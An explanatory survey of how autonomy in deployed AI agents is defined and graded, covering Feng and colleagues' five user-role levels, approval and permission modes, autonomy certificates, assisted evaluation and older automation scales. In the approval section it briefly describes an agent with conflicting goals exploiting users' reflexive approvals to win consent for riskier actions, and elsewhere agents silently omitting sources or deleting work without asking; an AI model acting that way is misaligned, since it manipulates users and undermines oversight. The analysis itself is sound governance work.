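# Levels of autonomy in deployed AI agents: how they are defined and which products reach the highest

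## What autonomy means in an AI agent

An AI agent is a software product, built on one or more AI models, that works on a task by taking actions through software tools. While a chatbot replies to a question about train times with text, an agent can open the railway's website, fill in the form and buy the ticket. Companies now sell agents that write and run code, operate a web browser, answer customers' emails or update a firm's sales records. These products differ in autonomy, the usual word for how much they do without the user's involvement. Some stop for the user's consent at every step, and others run for hours unattended.

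The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Computer scientists have used it in conflicting ways since the 1970s, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*, and the leading companies still disagree. OpenAI defines agents mainly by their independence, while Anthropic emphasizes a language model's control over its own process and tools. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic researchers of agents in use, defines an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it act. This definition is well suited to grading autonomy because it doesn't require an agent to be independent. A product that checks with its user before every click still counts as an agent with a low level of autonomy.

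### Model, scaffold and loop

The model in most current agents is a large language model, a program that on its own can only take in text, and often images, and produce text. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that turns it into a product. It supplies tools, selects what the model sees, applies the user's permissions and provides the interface. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its command-line coding agent, calls this layer the "agentic harness".

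A tool is a function that the model can request, such as reading a file, running a command or clicking a button. Each use of a tool is a tool call. The model produces a structured request with the tool's name and inputs, such as a flight search with two cities and a date. The scaffold runs the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes this cycle, which repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of requesting another tool call.

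Anthropic divides the work inside the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. Given a program with failing tests, Claude Code might run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. Each result shapes the next request, so nobody writes the sequence beforehand. This makes agents useful for tasks that a fixed script cannot handle, but it also means that users do not know exactly what an agent will do when they start it.

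Every tool call passes through the scaffold, so developers can make the agent pause there. Permissions are the rules that determine which tool calls run at once, which wait for a person and which the software blocks. Approval is a user's consent to one particular action before the agent takes it. In Grok Bot, according to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, a card shows the user the proposed operation and its inputs, and the agent waits for an answer. Under an auto-approve setting, the agent acts without asking the user about each action. xAI warns that an approval controls the proposed action and does not reverse work already completed, which is true of any such system.

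### Booking a trip

Suppose a user asks for a return flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel, for no more than €500 in total. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a product that can attempt this. ChatGPT operates a browser on a remote computer, so the user can close their laptop while it works. The table traces the task under the product's default settings, except in the first row, where products differ.

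| Step | What the agent does | Where the user stands |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Turns the request into steps: flights, hotels, total cost | Could be asked, if the product shows its plan and waits; otherwise can only watch |
| Open a travel site | Requests access to a website new to it | Asked for permission |
| Compare offers | Reads pages, sets filters, drops options | Not asked; can watch, stop the task or take over the browser |
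| Sign in | Pauses at the login page | Asked, and has to enter the password and any security code |
| Fill in the booking | Enters names, dates and baggage | Not asked; can step in as before |
| Pay | Presents the booking for confirmation | Asked to confirm |
| Check | Reads the receipt and compares the total with €500 | Can only watch; a refund depends on the airline and the hotel |

The agent's questions are mostly about access, identity and money. Many of the choices that determine whether the user gets a good trip are in the rows where the agent asks nothing, such as whether a six o'clock departure is acceptable and whether the €500 includes a suitcase. By the time the agent requests payment, it has already made those choices, and the user can only accept or refuse the finished itinerary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the same distinction using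 a research assistant. An assistant that consults its user asks what the final document should contain, while one that only seeks approval has already picked a format and asks the user to approve it.

Users can change some of these points in the settings. Choosing "Always allow" for websites removes the question in the second row, though OpenAI advises against it. The agent still asks about payments, because OpenAI treats access to a site and consent to a consequential action separately. *ChatGPT agent*, an earlier product that OpenAI has since withdrawn, was stricter on certain sites, where its "watch mode" required the user to supervise.

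Pauses also differ in what triggers them. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish checkpoints from escalation. A checkpoint stops the agent at a set step, whatever it has produced. Escalation is a stop that the agent initiates, for example because the instructions are ambiguous or its confidence in an answer is low. An auditor can confirm a checkpoint by inspecting the workflow, but has to observe the agent running to see whether it escalates when it should, because escalation depends on the model's behaviour. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "is designed to request confirmation" before a payment, which doesn't make clear whether that pause is a checkpoint or an escalation.

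The controls a product offers also don't always work. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the cloud browser sometimes asked the reviewer to take over, but the reviewer could not, in some cases because the interface had frozen. One review doesn't show how common this fault is, but it does mean that "can step in" in the table describes OpenAI's intention, which may not match a user's experience.

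### Autonomy, capability and agency

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Autonomy is separate from capability, which is how well an agent performs tasks. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) specifies that autonomy means only automation without a person in the loop, and does not imply that the agent has a will.

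Agency is a third property. Feng and colleagues understand it as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which for software depends largely on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency but high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background, working through large volumes of sums without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy. Similarly, a travel program that checks fares every hour for six months but can only send alerts is highly autonomous and can do almost no harm. A program that holds a credit card but asks before opening each page has little autonomy, though it could do more harm.

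High autonomy alone is therefore a poor measure of danger, which depends largely on what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo the result. Safin and Balta note that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, regardless of who authorised it, so a non-refundable ticket stays non-refundable even if the user approved the purchase.

They also dispute how far the separation holds in practice. In regulated settings such as public administration, they argue, autonomy and agency are linked. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a person has to correct its errors, so its scope of action has to be limited to what the model can handle reliably. Capability also limits autonomy, since an agent that cannot get past a login page will stop for help however much autonomy its developers intended. This does not refute Feng and colleagues' claim that developers can set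 autonomy separately from these other factors, but setting it without considering them is risky.

### Designed, permitted and exercised autonomy

Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy covers design. People also use the word for two other things, and many disagreements about how autonomous a product is come from mixing these meanings.

Designed autonomy is how far the developer built the product to work without its user, including which ways to intervene the developer provided or left out. Permitted autonomy is what the current settings let the agent do without asking. Exercised autonomy is how long the agent works in real sessions before it stops, and how often a person steps in. Designed and permitted autonomy overlap somewhat because the developer chooses the default settings, but a user or an employer can change them.

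Claude Code shows how much the three can differ. Anthropic designed it to chain dozens of actions together and correct its course along the way, while the user can interrupt at any point. At the start of 2026, however, the default settings required the user to approve each action. The documentation would therefore have supported quite different ratings of the product, depending on whether they were based on its architecture or its defaults.

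On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in "auto mode", as it had announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode a second model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it classes as risky. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode is now the built-in starting point for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code on every plan. The agent still reads, acts and checks its work in the same loop, but for users who had kept the old default, the change gave the agent more permitted autonomy.

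Usage records show that many users gave an agent more autonomy than its default settings did, although most turns were short. Anthropic measured the length of turns, meaning the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop, in the months when manual approval was still the default. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and at the January peak roughly one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. Even then, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them, and the rate passed 40% among those with 750. By June 2026, Anthropic reports, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses almost all permission prompts.

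Even when the agent did ask for permission, users approved 97% of the prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which careful users would also approve. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, however, users rejected 39% of them. People do seem to exercise much more judgement about the direction of the work than about repeated requests to run commands. Users who approve everything unread are in effect only watching the agent, even though their approval is formally required. In an August 2026 post about the new default, the programmer Simon Willison agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real", but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims for the automated reviewer.

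A claim that an agent is "highly autonomous" can be checked only if it specifies whether it refers to how much autonomy the agent can handle, how much it is permitted, or how much it exercises. For example, Anthropic concludes from its usage records that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. This conclusion compares capability with exercised autonomy, so settings that permit a great deal of autonomy do not contradict it.

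### The question and the evidence

Staufer and colleagues reviewed 30 widely used agents. The AI Agent Index website places 13 of them at "frontier levels of autonomy", the upper end of a five-level scale on which the user's role shrinks from operator to observer. The reviewers found agent-specific safety evaluations, which test the whole product with its tools and permissions rather than the model alone, for only four of the 13. These findings leave open which products actually act at that level and whether the shortage of such tests makes human oversight more important.

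Evidence about an agent's autonomy comes from several kinds of sources. Product documentation gives the developer's own account of the autonomy an agent is designed and permitted to have. Usage records show the autonomy it exercises, but few companies release them. Published safety evaluations show what a developer tested, and whether the test covered the product or only its model. Controlled tests measure how well agents work alone and whether they stay within what the user authorised. Incident reports show how agents have failed in real use, but seldom how often.

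## The five-level scale based on the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington sort agents by the role their user plays. The user is an operator at the lowest level of autonomy, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and, at the highest level, an observer. Here, "user" means the person or agent that makes the initial request. For example, when a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user.

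| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who decides | What makes the agent stop | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user | The user | It acts only when called, and its own suggestions wait for approval | Full control of the work |
| L2, collaborator | Both | Both, each on their own tasks | An obstacle, a handover or a takeover by the user | Can edit the agent's work and take it over at any point |
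| L3, consultant | The agent, with feedback from the user | Mostly the agent, after asking about preferences and direction | A need for the user's expertise, preferences or private information | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| L4, approver | The agent | The agent, except where it needs approval | A failure it cannot resolve, missing credentials or a consequential action | Can approve or refuse, and can list in advance the actions that need approval |
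| L5, observer | The agent | The agent | Only the end of the task or the off-switch | Can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The paper also places some systems on the scale as they stood in June 2025. It puts Microsoft Copilot at L1 and the coding agent Devin at L4, but its only examples at L5 are two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist.

### One request at five levels

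Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same request and the same agent. The agent's model is comparable to OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent of 2025, which could operate a graphical interface. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares a computer with its user. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

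At L1 the user breaks this question into smaller jobs and does most of them. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine. It summarises a report on request, and offers to complete lines of code once the user has downloaded some data and opened a code editor. It leaves judgements, such as which source is more reliable, to the user. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for expert work in which errors have serious consequences or someone must be accountable for the result, and for people who are still learning the skill.

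The L2 agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. In the example, the user hands over the reading and summarising but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. The two work in parallel and put their findings in a shared document. When the agent reaches a paywalled article, it tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent repeats the same search endlessly or cites papers that do not exist, the user can take over its part of the work. One disadvantage compared with L1 is that the agent may be busy with its own tasks when the user wants it.

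At L3 the agent takes charge of the plan. It proposes a broad literature review, closer reading of a few works, a set of research questions and then a search for data. If the user wants to see the questions before any data work, they have to say so, and the agent then rewrites its plan. The agent also asks which topics deserve more depth and checks its references with the user. The user can comment on the document, pause the agent and ask it to redo earlier steps, but cannot freely edit the text or take control. To be useful, the agent has to learn what the user knows and when to consult them, so Feng and colleagues expect it to need a training period.

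Before the L4 agent starts, the user can specify which actions need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent displays its plan but does not wait for comments. It asks for passwords when its sources require them and skips any other articles it cannot open. It chooses the dataset itself and next contacts the user only if an analysis tool requires an API key, which is a password for software. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis to avoid the tool. Before writing up the results, it asks the user to approve a casual, bulleted format and suggests others only if the user refuses.

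At L5, the same request produces a finished report, with code analysis and figures, without any contact with the user in between. The agent revises its plan as it reads, downloads government datasets and rewrites the report several times. When something blocks it, it tries again or finds another way.

At higher levels, the user also knows less about what the report leaves out. At L2 the user knows about the paywalled article because they decided to skip it. At L4 the agent may drop an article without mentioning it. At L5 the user could discover the gap only by reading the logs, which they may have little reason to do if the report looks polished.

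### The boundary between Level 4 and Level 5

An L4 agent contacts its user only to resolve a blocker, something that prevents it from continuing on its own. Feng and colleagues count three things as blockers: a failure that halts the work, credentials the user has not shared, and a consequential action that needs sign-off. Agents at lower levels also stop for these reasons, and to seek collaboration or advice.

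L5 removes even this contact. The user can watch through activity logs and shut everything down, but cannot answer a question, correct a mistake or redirect the work. An agent could run for a week without asking anything and still fall short of L5 if its user was able to send it a correction during that time. ChatGPT's cloud browser cannot qualify, however rarely it asks for help, because it lets the user take over.

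Later works that adopt the scale describe the top level differently. In Safin and Balta's version, the L5 user monitors the agent "and can intervene". The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, lets the user only monitor the agent and does not mention an off-switch. A product that never asks the user for anything but accepts corrections would be L5 under Safin and Balta's version but not under Feng and colleagues'. The number of products counted as L5 therefore depends on which wording the raters used.

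The scale also defines levels by both when the agent asks for help and which controls the user has, and a product can match a different level on each. The travel-booking agent in the previous section asks questions typical of L4, but its user can take over the browser at any point, which is a defining control of L2. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browser agent, at L2, but they give no general rule for products that combine the controls of one level with the behaviour of another. Their own L4 example does not quite fit the definition either. Choosing bullet points for a report is hardly consequential, so an agent that strictly followed the definition would not have asked about it unless the user had put formatting on the list beforehand.

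### Autonomy as a design decision

The example is meant to support the paper's main thesis, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. The five versions differ only in when the agent involves its user and what the user can do in response. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers with a more capable model don't have to build a more autonomous product, and that greater autonomy doesn't in itself make a product better. Some earlier scales link autonomy and capability. Morris and colleagues, whose scale Lassiter and Bent describe, expect higher levels of autonomy to come with progress towards general AI.

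The thesis is most convincing for reductions in autonomy. A developer can nearly always make a capable agent pause more often. Removing every pause from a weak agent is just as easy, but the agent may then produce a bad report without anyone noticing. Feng and colleagues warn that small errors can compound when no user intervenes, and they think the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They say L5 may be justified where the agent works in a closed environment that keeps its actions from affecting the outside world, or where the material is so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

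The scale doesn't tell a developer which level to choose for a given job. Zheng, Dong and colleagues, who review AI projects for risk at ExxonMobil, make this criticism in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). They find the user roles clear and widely applicable, but object that the scale offers no method for assessing what an agent can do or what would happen if it went wrong. Their own procedure determines the highest level the agent is capable of, then permits that level or a lower one depending on the risk. The criticism is fair, although Feng and colleagues did say that their sketches were descriptions, not recommendations.

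A scale based on the user's role can also obscure who chose the agent's autonomy level. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, notes that the person working with an agent may not have chosen that level and may not be the one who benefits from it. For example, a company that switches off most approval requests can effectively make an employee an observer without the employee's agreement.

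### The weak points of approval

Feng and colleagues recommend L4 for work that involves many lower-stakes decisions, where constant questions would tire the user. They also raise several problems with it, including "meaningless rubber stamping", the reflexive approval that Anthropic suspects among Claude Code's users. They leave open how a product could keep an approver engaged. They add that an agent whose objective conflicts with the user's could exploit this inattention and gradually persuade the user to approve riskier actions.

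Approval also depends on the agent asking at the right moment. A developer can instruct an agent to seek consent before consequential actions, but the agent still has to recognise them. Deleting a folder, for example, might be routine tidying or might destroy the only copy of someone's work. If the agent wrongly judges the deletion to be routine, it doesn't ask, and a user who hears from it only when it asks gets no warning. This seems more serious than rubber-stamping, because even a careful user has no chance to refuse.

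Letting users list actions in advance helps only with the actions they think of. Forkast reports that Chinese rules for AI agents place a similar duty on developers, who must sort an agent's decisions into those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. This leaves less to the agent's judgement, but the developer has to foresee which decisions will matter.

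If the user's approval is a weak check, the difference in risk between L4 and L5 may be small. Feng and colleagues make this point about corporate safety frameworks, some of which set risk thresholds by whether an AI system can complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning its own revenue. An L5 agent that completes such a task alone would cross the threshold. An L4 agent that needs only one click from its user to complete it would not, even though the two are about equally risky.

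### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify how autonomous an agent may be. An autonomy certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent can operate in a particular environment. The issuer might be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. Other developers and other agents could read it before working with the certified agent.

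To obtain a certificate, the developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would then run private tests and grant the certificate if the agent's behaviour matched the case. Otherwise, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case.

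A certificate of this kind could support a safety argument, though it would not show that an agent is safe. For example, it could support the claim that an L3 agent is acceptable in some high-stakes setting because it will consult its user before acting. It could also help evaluators decide what to test. They might concentrate on long-term planning in L4 and L5 agents, and on how L2 and L3 agents decide when to ask for feedback. Developers who combine agents could use it too, since a team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while L5 agents might communicate so little that the system would be hard to steer or debug.

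Each certificate would cover one environment and one set of technical specifications, including the model, prompts and tools. A change to either would require renewal. For instance, a new tool that can alter a database creates situations in which the agent should ask for approval. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor updates, but the burden could still be heavy because every change of model alters the specifications. Some later proposals handle changes automatically. *ARC* (2026), a scheme for robots, suspends a permission and lowers it by one level when its conditions lapse. *Soei* (2026) would demote a coding agent if, for example, a model upgrade made its results worse in repeated tests.

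User settings are a further difficulty that the proposal does not address. Claude Code has a mode that bypasses almost all permission prompts. A certificate stating Claude Code's maximum level would have to reflect that mode, even for customers who never turn it on, or apply only to installations where an administrator has locked the setting.

No organisation appears to have issued an autonomy certificate by December 2026, though the five levels are in use elsewhere, including in the TrustX framework. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which concerns agents that analyse satellite images during crises, may be the closest attempt to tie the levels to evidence. It adapts the five user roles and sets out the evidence an agent needs for each. The first test includes unanswerable questions and checks whether the agent succeeds consistently and declines when it should. No agent has formally passed,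 partly because no existing benchmark reports both measures. The paper concludes that current evidence supports only L1 and L2 in this field.

Another form of agent certification is AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes it as an assessment of specific agent deployments and their safeguards. Certification involves quarterly adversarial testing and annual reviews of controls, according to the Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025). The standards company BSI audits the operational controls. In October 2026, the American accountants' institute AICPA partnered with the underwriting company on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026).

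AIUC-1 has the outside examiner and repeated checks that Feng and colleagues wanted. However, the registry lists its subjects as security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and governance, with no maximum level of autonomy among them. A buyer could learn that an agent's safeguards passed testing but not how often the agent will consult anyone. The US government's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, does not obviously fill this gap either. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's priorities as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity.

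### Assisted evaluation

An issuer would also need to establish an agent's level. Feng and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks cannot show this because they measure only capability. Inspecting the agent's code takes little effort but misses how the agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts benchmark tasks with a user on standby. The user, who may be a person or another AI agent, records their involvement.

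The evaluators first choose a success threshold, T, and proceed as follows:

1. They run the agent with no user involvement. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, they rate it L5.
2. If it falls short, they run it again with a user who does what an L4 user would do, such as approving and rejecting actions. In each further round the user becomes more involved, moving on to the feedback of L3 and then to the lower levels.
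3. When the agent reaches T on all the tasks, they use the record of the user's involvement to assign a level.

An L1 rating takes five rounds, so evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect. If the agent succeeds there, they try again with less user involvement. If it fails, they try with more.

Suppose that T is 80% and that an agent attempts three research tasks 20 times each per round. These invented results show how the rating works:

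| User involvement | Summarise reports | Analyse a dataset | Review paywalled literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 (90%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Approvals and credentials (L4) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Feedback and preferences added (L3) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |

The agent fails the literature review on its own because it cannot log in to most of the journals. It does much better with credentials, but its score of 75% is still below the threshold. It passes all three tasks when the user also advises it on what to read, so the evaluators rate it L3.

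That rating is fragile, because the agent would have reached L4 with one more success in the second round, with T lowered to 75%, or with the three tasks averaged, since the second round's average is 83%. An easier test therefore produces a higher autonomy rating, which is awkward if the rating determines how much freedom the agent gets. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) avoids this by requiring more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level.

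The example also reveals little about the agent's design. Suppose the developer installs a better model, and the agent now completes the literature review without help 17 times out of 20. Its rating rises from L3 to L5 because it is more capable, even though the product has the same pauses and controls as before.

The result is different when the design includes compulsory pauses. A capable agent that must consult its user before every action fails the first round because there is no user to answer, so it never starts. It passes only when someone supplies the input it is waiting for, so its low rating correctly reflects its design. But if the developer lets it continue with its best guess after a minute of silence, it might pass the first round and earn an L5 rating, even though it would still ask dozens of questions in normal use.

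Assisted evaluation therefore measures the least help with which an agent can succeed. This matches designed autonomy when the agent refuses to continue without its user, and is otherwise closer to capability. Feng and colleagues want to measure the involvement an agent requests, but their procedure looks for the minimum it needs. Assisted evaluation is still more informative than a pure capability measure. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), for example, defines autonomy as the hardest level of task that an agent can complete from start to finish above a set success rate. That measure cannot distinguish an agent that needs a password from one that needs constant direction.

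Evaluators could report the two quantities separately. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on AI systems for chemistry, suggests dividing the number of mandatory human checks by the number of consequential decisions in a workflow. With three checks and twelve such decisions, the rate is 0.25 regardless of the agent's success rate, which the paper gives separately. To measure the questions that an agent chooses to ask, evaluators would have to keep a user available throughout and count the requests. They might also want to distinguish between kinds of question, since a travel agent that asks for a passport number is not meaningfully less autonomous. The scoring guide in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) penalises unnecessary steering by the user but not questions about essential facts that only the user knows.

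To certify an agent at L3, the issuer needs an autonomy case showing that the agent does not operate at a higher level, so that it consults its user even when it could finish the job alone. An assisted evaluation that ends at L3 shows only that the agent did not reach the threshold with less help. To test the claim properly, the issuer would have to give the agent tasks that it can easily complete by itself and see whether it still consults the user.

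## Other scales, and the case against a single ladder

Numbered scales of automation are older than AI agents. The TrustX framework traces them to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who in 1978 published ten levels for operating undersea vehicles remotely. At level 1, the person makes every decision without the computer's help. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it carries out the action unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports to the person afterwards.

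The step from level 5 to level 6 still matters for agents. If the user is asleep, a level 5 agent waits until morning for approval, while a level 6 agent, which acts unless the user objects, may already have paid for a flight. The user roles proposed by Feng and colleagues include no separate level for agents that act unless the user objects.

A single level cannot describe a machine that gathers information by itself but leaves the decisions to a person. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed setting a separate level for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. When ChatGPT's cloud browser books a trip, for example, it is near full automation on the first three functions but at about level 5 on the fourth, because it needs the user's confirmation before it pays.

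The best-known scale is J3016, the standard for driving automation from the engineering association SAE International. It has six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver stays engaged. A Level 3 car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under its stated conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

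J3016 calls those conditions, which can include road type, weather and speed, the operational design domain. A shuttle that circles a closed campus and a taxi that serves a whole city can both be Level 4, so a passenger who doesn't know the domain learns little from the level. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) keeps an equivalent of the domain when it adapts the standard to company software. It replaces road conditions with the range of situations for which a policy is valid, and a safe stop with a rollback to a stable state. Most scales for AI agents borrow the numbers from J3016 but leave the domain vague.

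### What each scale grades

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) mainly grades capability, meaning how well a system performs compared with skilled adults and over how wide a range of tasks. A separate scale grades autonomy by the role the AI plays. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, level 0 involves no AI, and at levels 1 to 5 the AI is, in turn, a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but the right level still depends on the context, including safety.

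Two of these names, "consultant" and "collaborator", can be confusing because Feng and colleagues use them for the user instead of the AI. The consultant is the AI at level 2 on the first scale, but the user at L3 on Feng's. The two scales also put the names in opposite order, with the collaborator above the consultant only on the first.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a scale adapted directly from J3016. It grades how much of the work a system does without oversight from its principal, the person or group that directs it. At A.2, the system performs a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control. At A.3, it does most tasks independently but needs input on critical decisions. At A.4, it can do everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5, it can do everything without any oversight.

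Users hardly appear in the scale of Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. It grades how much of a program's flow the model controls, in five steps:

1. The program displays the model's output, which has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model picks one of several paths that a programmer has written.
3. The model chooses which function to run and with what inputs.
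4. The model decides whether to continue and what to do next, as in the agent loop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

A reviewer can often determine an agent's step by reading the software, without watching anyone use it. But a coding agent that asks before every command can end up on the same step as one that never asks. Mitchell and colleagues' prose definition of a fully autonomous agent is narrower than their fifth step because it requires code "beyond predefined constraints", so a strict sandbox might keep an agent below the top step.

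*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) grades agents by their ability to make decisions independently of a human teammate. An L2 agent handles well-defined parts of a job, like a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room but needs help with new obstacles. An L3 agent must also decide when to return control to a person. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. An L4 agent has continuous autonomy within constraints, and a person can override it. An L5 agent has full autonomy in all conditions.

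L3 requires an agent to recognise its own limits, a skill that no change of settings can supply. An agent without that skill stays at L2 even if its owner removes every approval prompt.

### One agent on four scales

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes one configuration in enough detail to grade its autonomy. The study used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging apps, files and a command line. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with unrestricted use of the command line, an email account and permission to edit its own instructions. By default, the software woke the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. The agent's owner could reach it through the chat service Discord.

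The agents exercised much less autonomy than this setup permitted. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to start. The agents also tended to ask for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act alone.

Shapira and colleagues, who include Mirsky, assigned the L2 rating in the table. The other three ratings come from applying the published definitions to the group's description.

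| Scale | What it grades | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 2 (consultant), on a scale of 0 to 5 | It did substantial work, but mostly when a person started it |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Work done without oversight | A.3, on a scale of 0 to 5 | It answered routine email alone and referred unusual messages to its owner |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control of the program | Highest of five steps | It could write scripts and run them |
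| Mirsky | Independent decisions, including when to hand over | L2, on a scale of 0 to 5 | It did not reliably recognise tasks beyond its competence |

The A.3 rating is debatable, since an agent that gets stuck as often as these did arguably needs the engaged principal of A.2. The two ratings of 2 measure different things. If the developers repaired the scheduler and the agent then started most of its own work, its rating would rise on Morris and colleagues' scale but not on Mirsky's. If a better model enabled the agent to recognise when a task was too hard, the agent could reach Mirsky's L3 without starting any more of its own work.

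That second improvement could lower the agent's rating on Feng and colleagues' scale, where an agent that consults its user more often is less autonomous. A buyer who wanted "no more than Level 2" on Mirsky's scale for safety would exclude the agents able to stop when they should.

Other raters have put OpenClaw higher than Shapira and colleagues' L2. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) find in *ASTELD* that its design allows it to operate at up to L4 on a scale from the European think tank Interface. That scale runs from tools that need an instruction for every action to agents that operate without human oversight. Zheng and colleagues mention that some people may see OpenClaw as approaching C5, the top of their capability scale. These ratings are compatible with the L2 rating because they concern different properties, but headlines about a "Level 2 agent" and a "Level 4 agent" would seem to describe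 different products.

### Rating capability and permission separately

ExxonMobil's procedure, which Zheng and colleagues devised, addresses one source of this confusion by giving each system two ratings. The C levels describe what the system can do, from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, an agent that can run a whole operation. The A levels describe what the company allows it to do. At A1 and A2 people do the work, with the agent limited to advice at A2. At A3 the agent acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to reverse them or another safeguard against harm. At A4 people set the goal and constraints without supervising each step, and at A5 they set only policies and boundaries.

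The company runs two systems below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Each of its agents is C3, but together they can plan and complete a repair from a general request, so the reviewers rated the whole system C4. They allow it only A3 because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data. The second system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It is capable of C3 but runs at A2, as an adviser, because nobody can easily check its conclusions against an independent record, and installing equipment of the wrong size in a well cannot be undone.

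Because the ratings are separate, the company can move the first system between A2 and A3 without reassessing its capability. A single scale would make that change look as if the agent had become better or worse. Two examples from the company that designed the method do not show that other reviewers would reach the same ratings, and Zheng and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### The objections to levels

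Separating capability from permission does not answer critics who reject levels altogether. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop trying to define levels of autonomy. People may delegate some of a mission's functions to a computer while keeping others, so a system can be at several levels at once. The division also changes during a mission. For example, a drone might fly to an area by itself and then give an operator control of its camera. A single level does not show which functions the computer performs or when. The task force also thought that levels lead designers to focus on the computer rather than on how it works with its operators.

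In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues call it a myth that levels of autonomy are useful. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. ExxonMobil now draws a similar distinction between capability and permission. Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that no machine is autonomous in general, only for particular tasks in particular situations.

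Both criticisms apply to current agents. A coding agent that submits a plan for approval and then works in auto mode consults its user for the first few minutes and acts alone for the next hour. Averaging the two levels of autonomy would describe neither stage, and reporting only the higher one would hide the stage when the user had the most influence.

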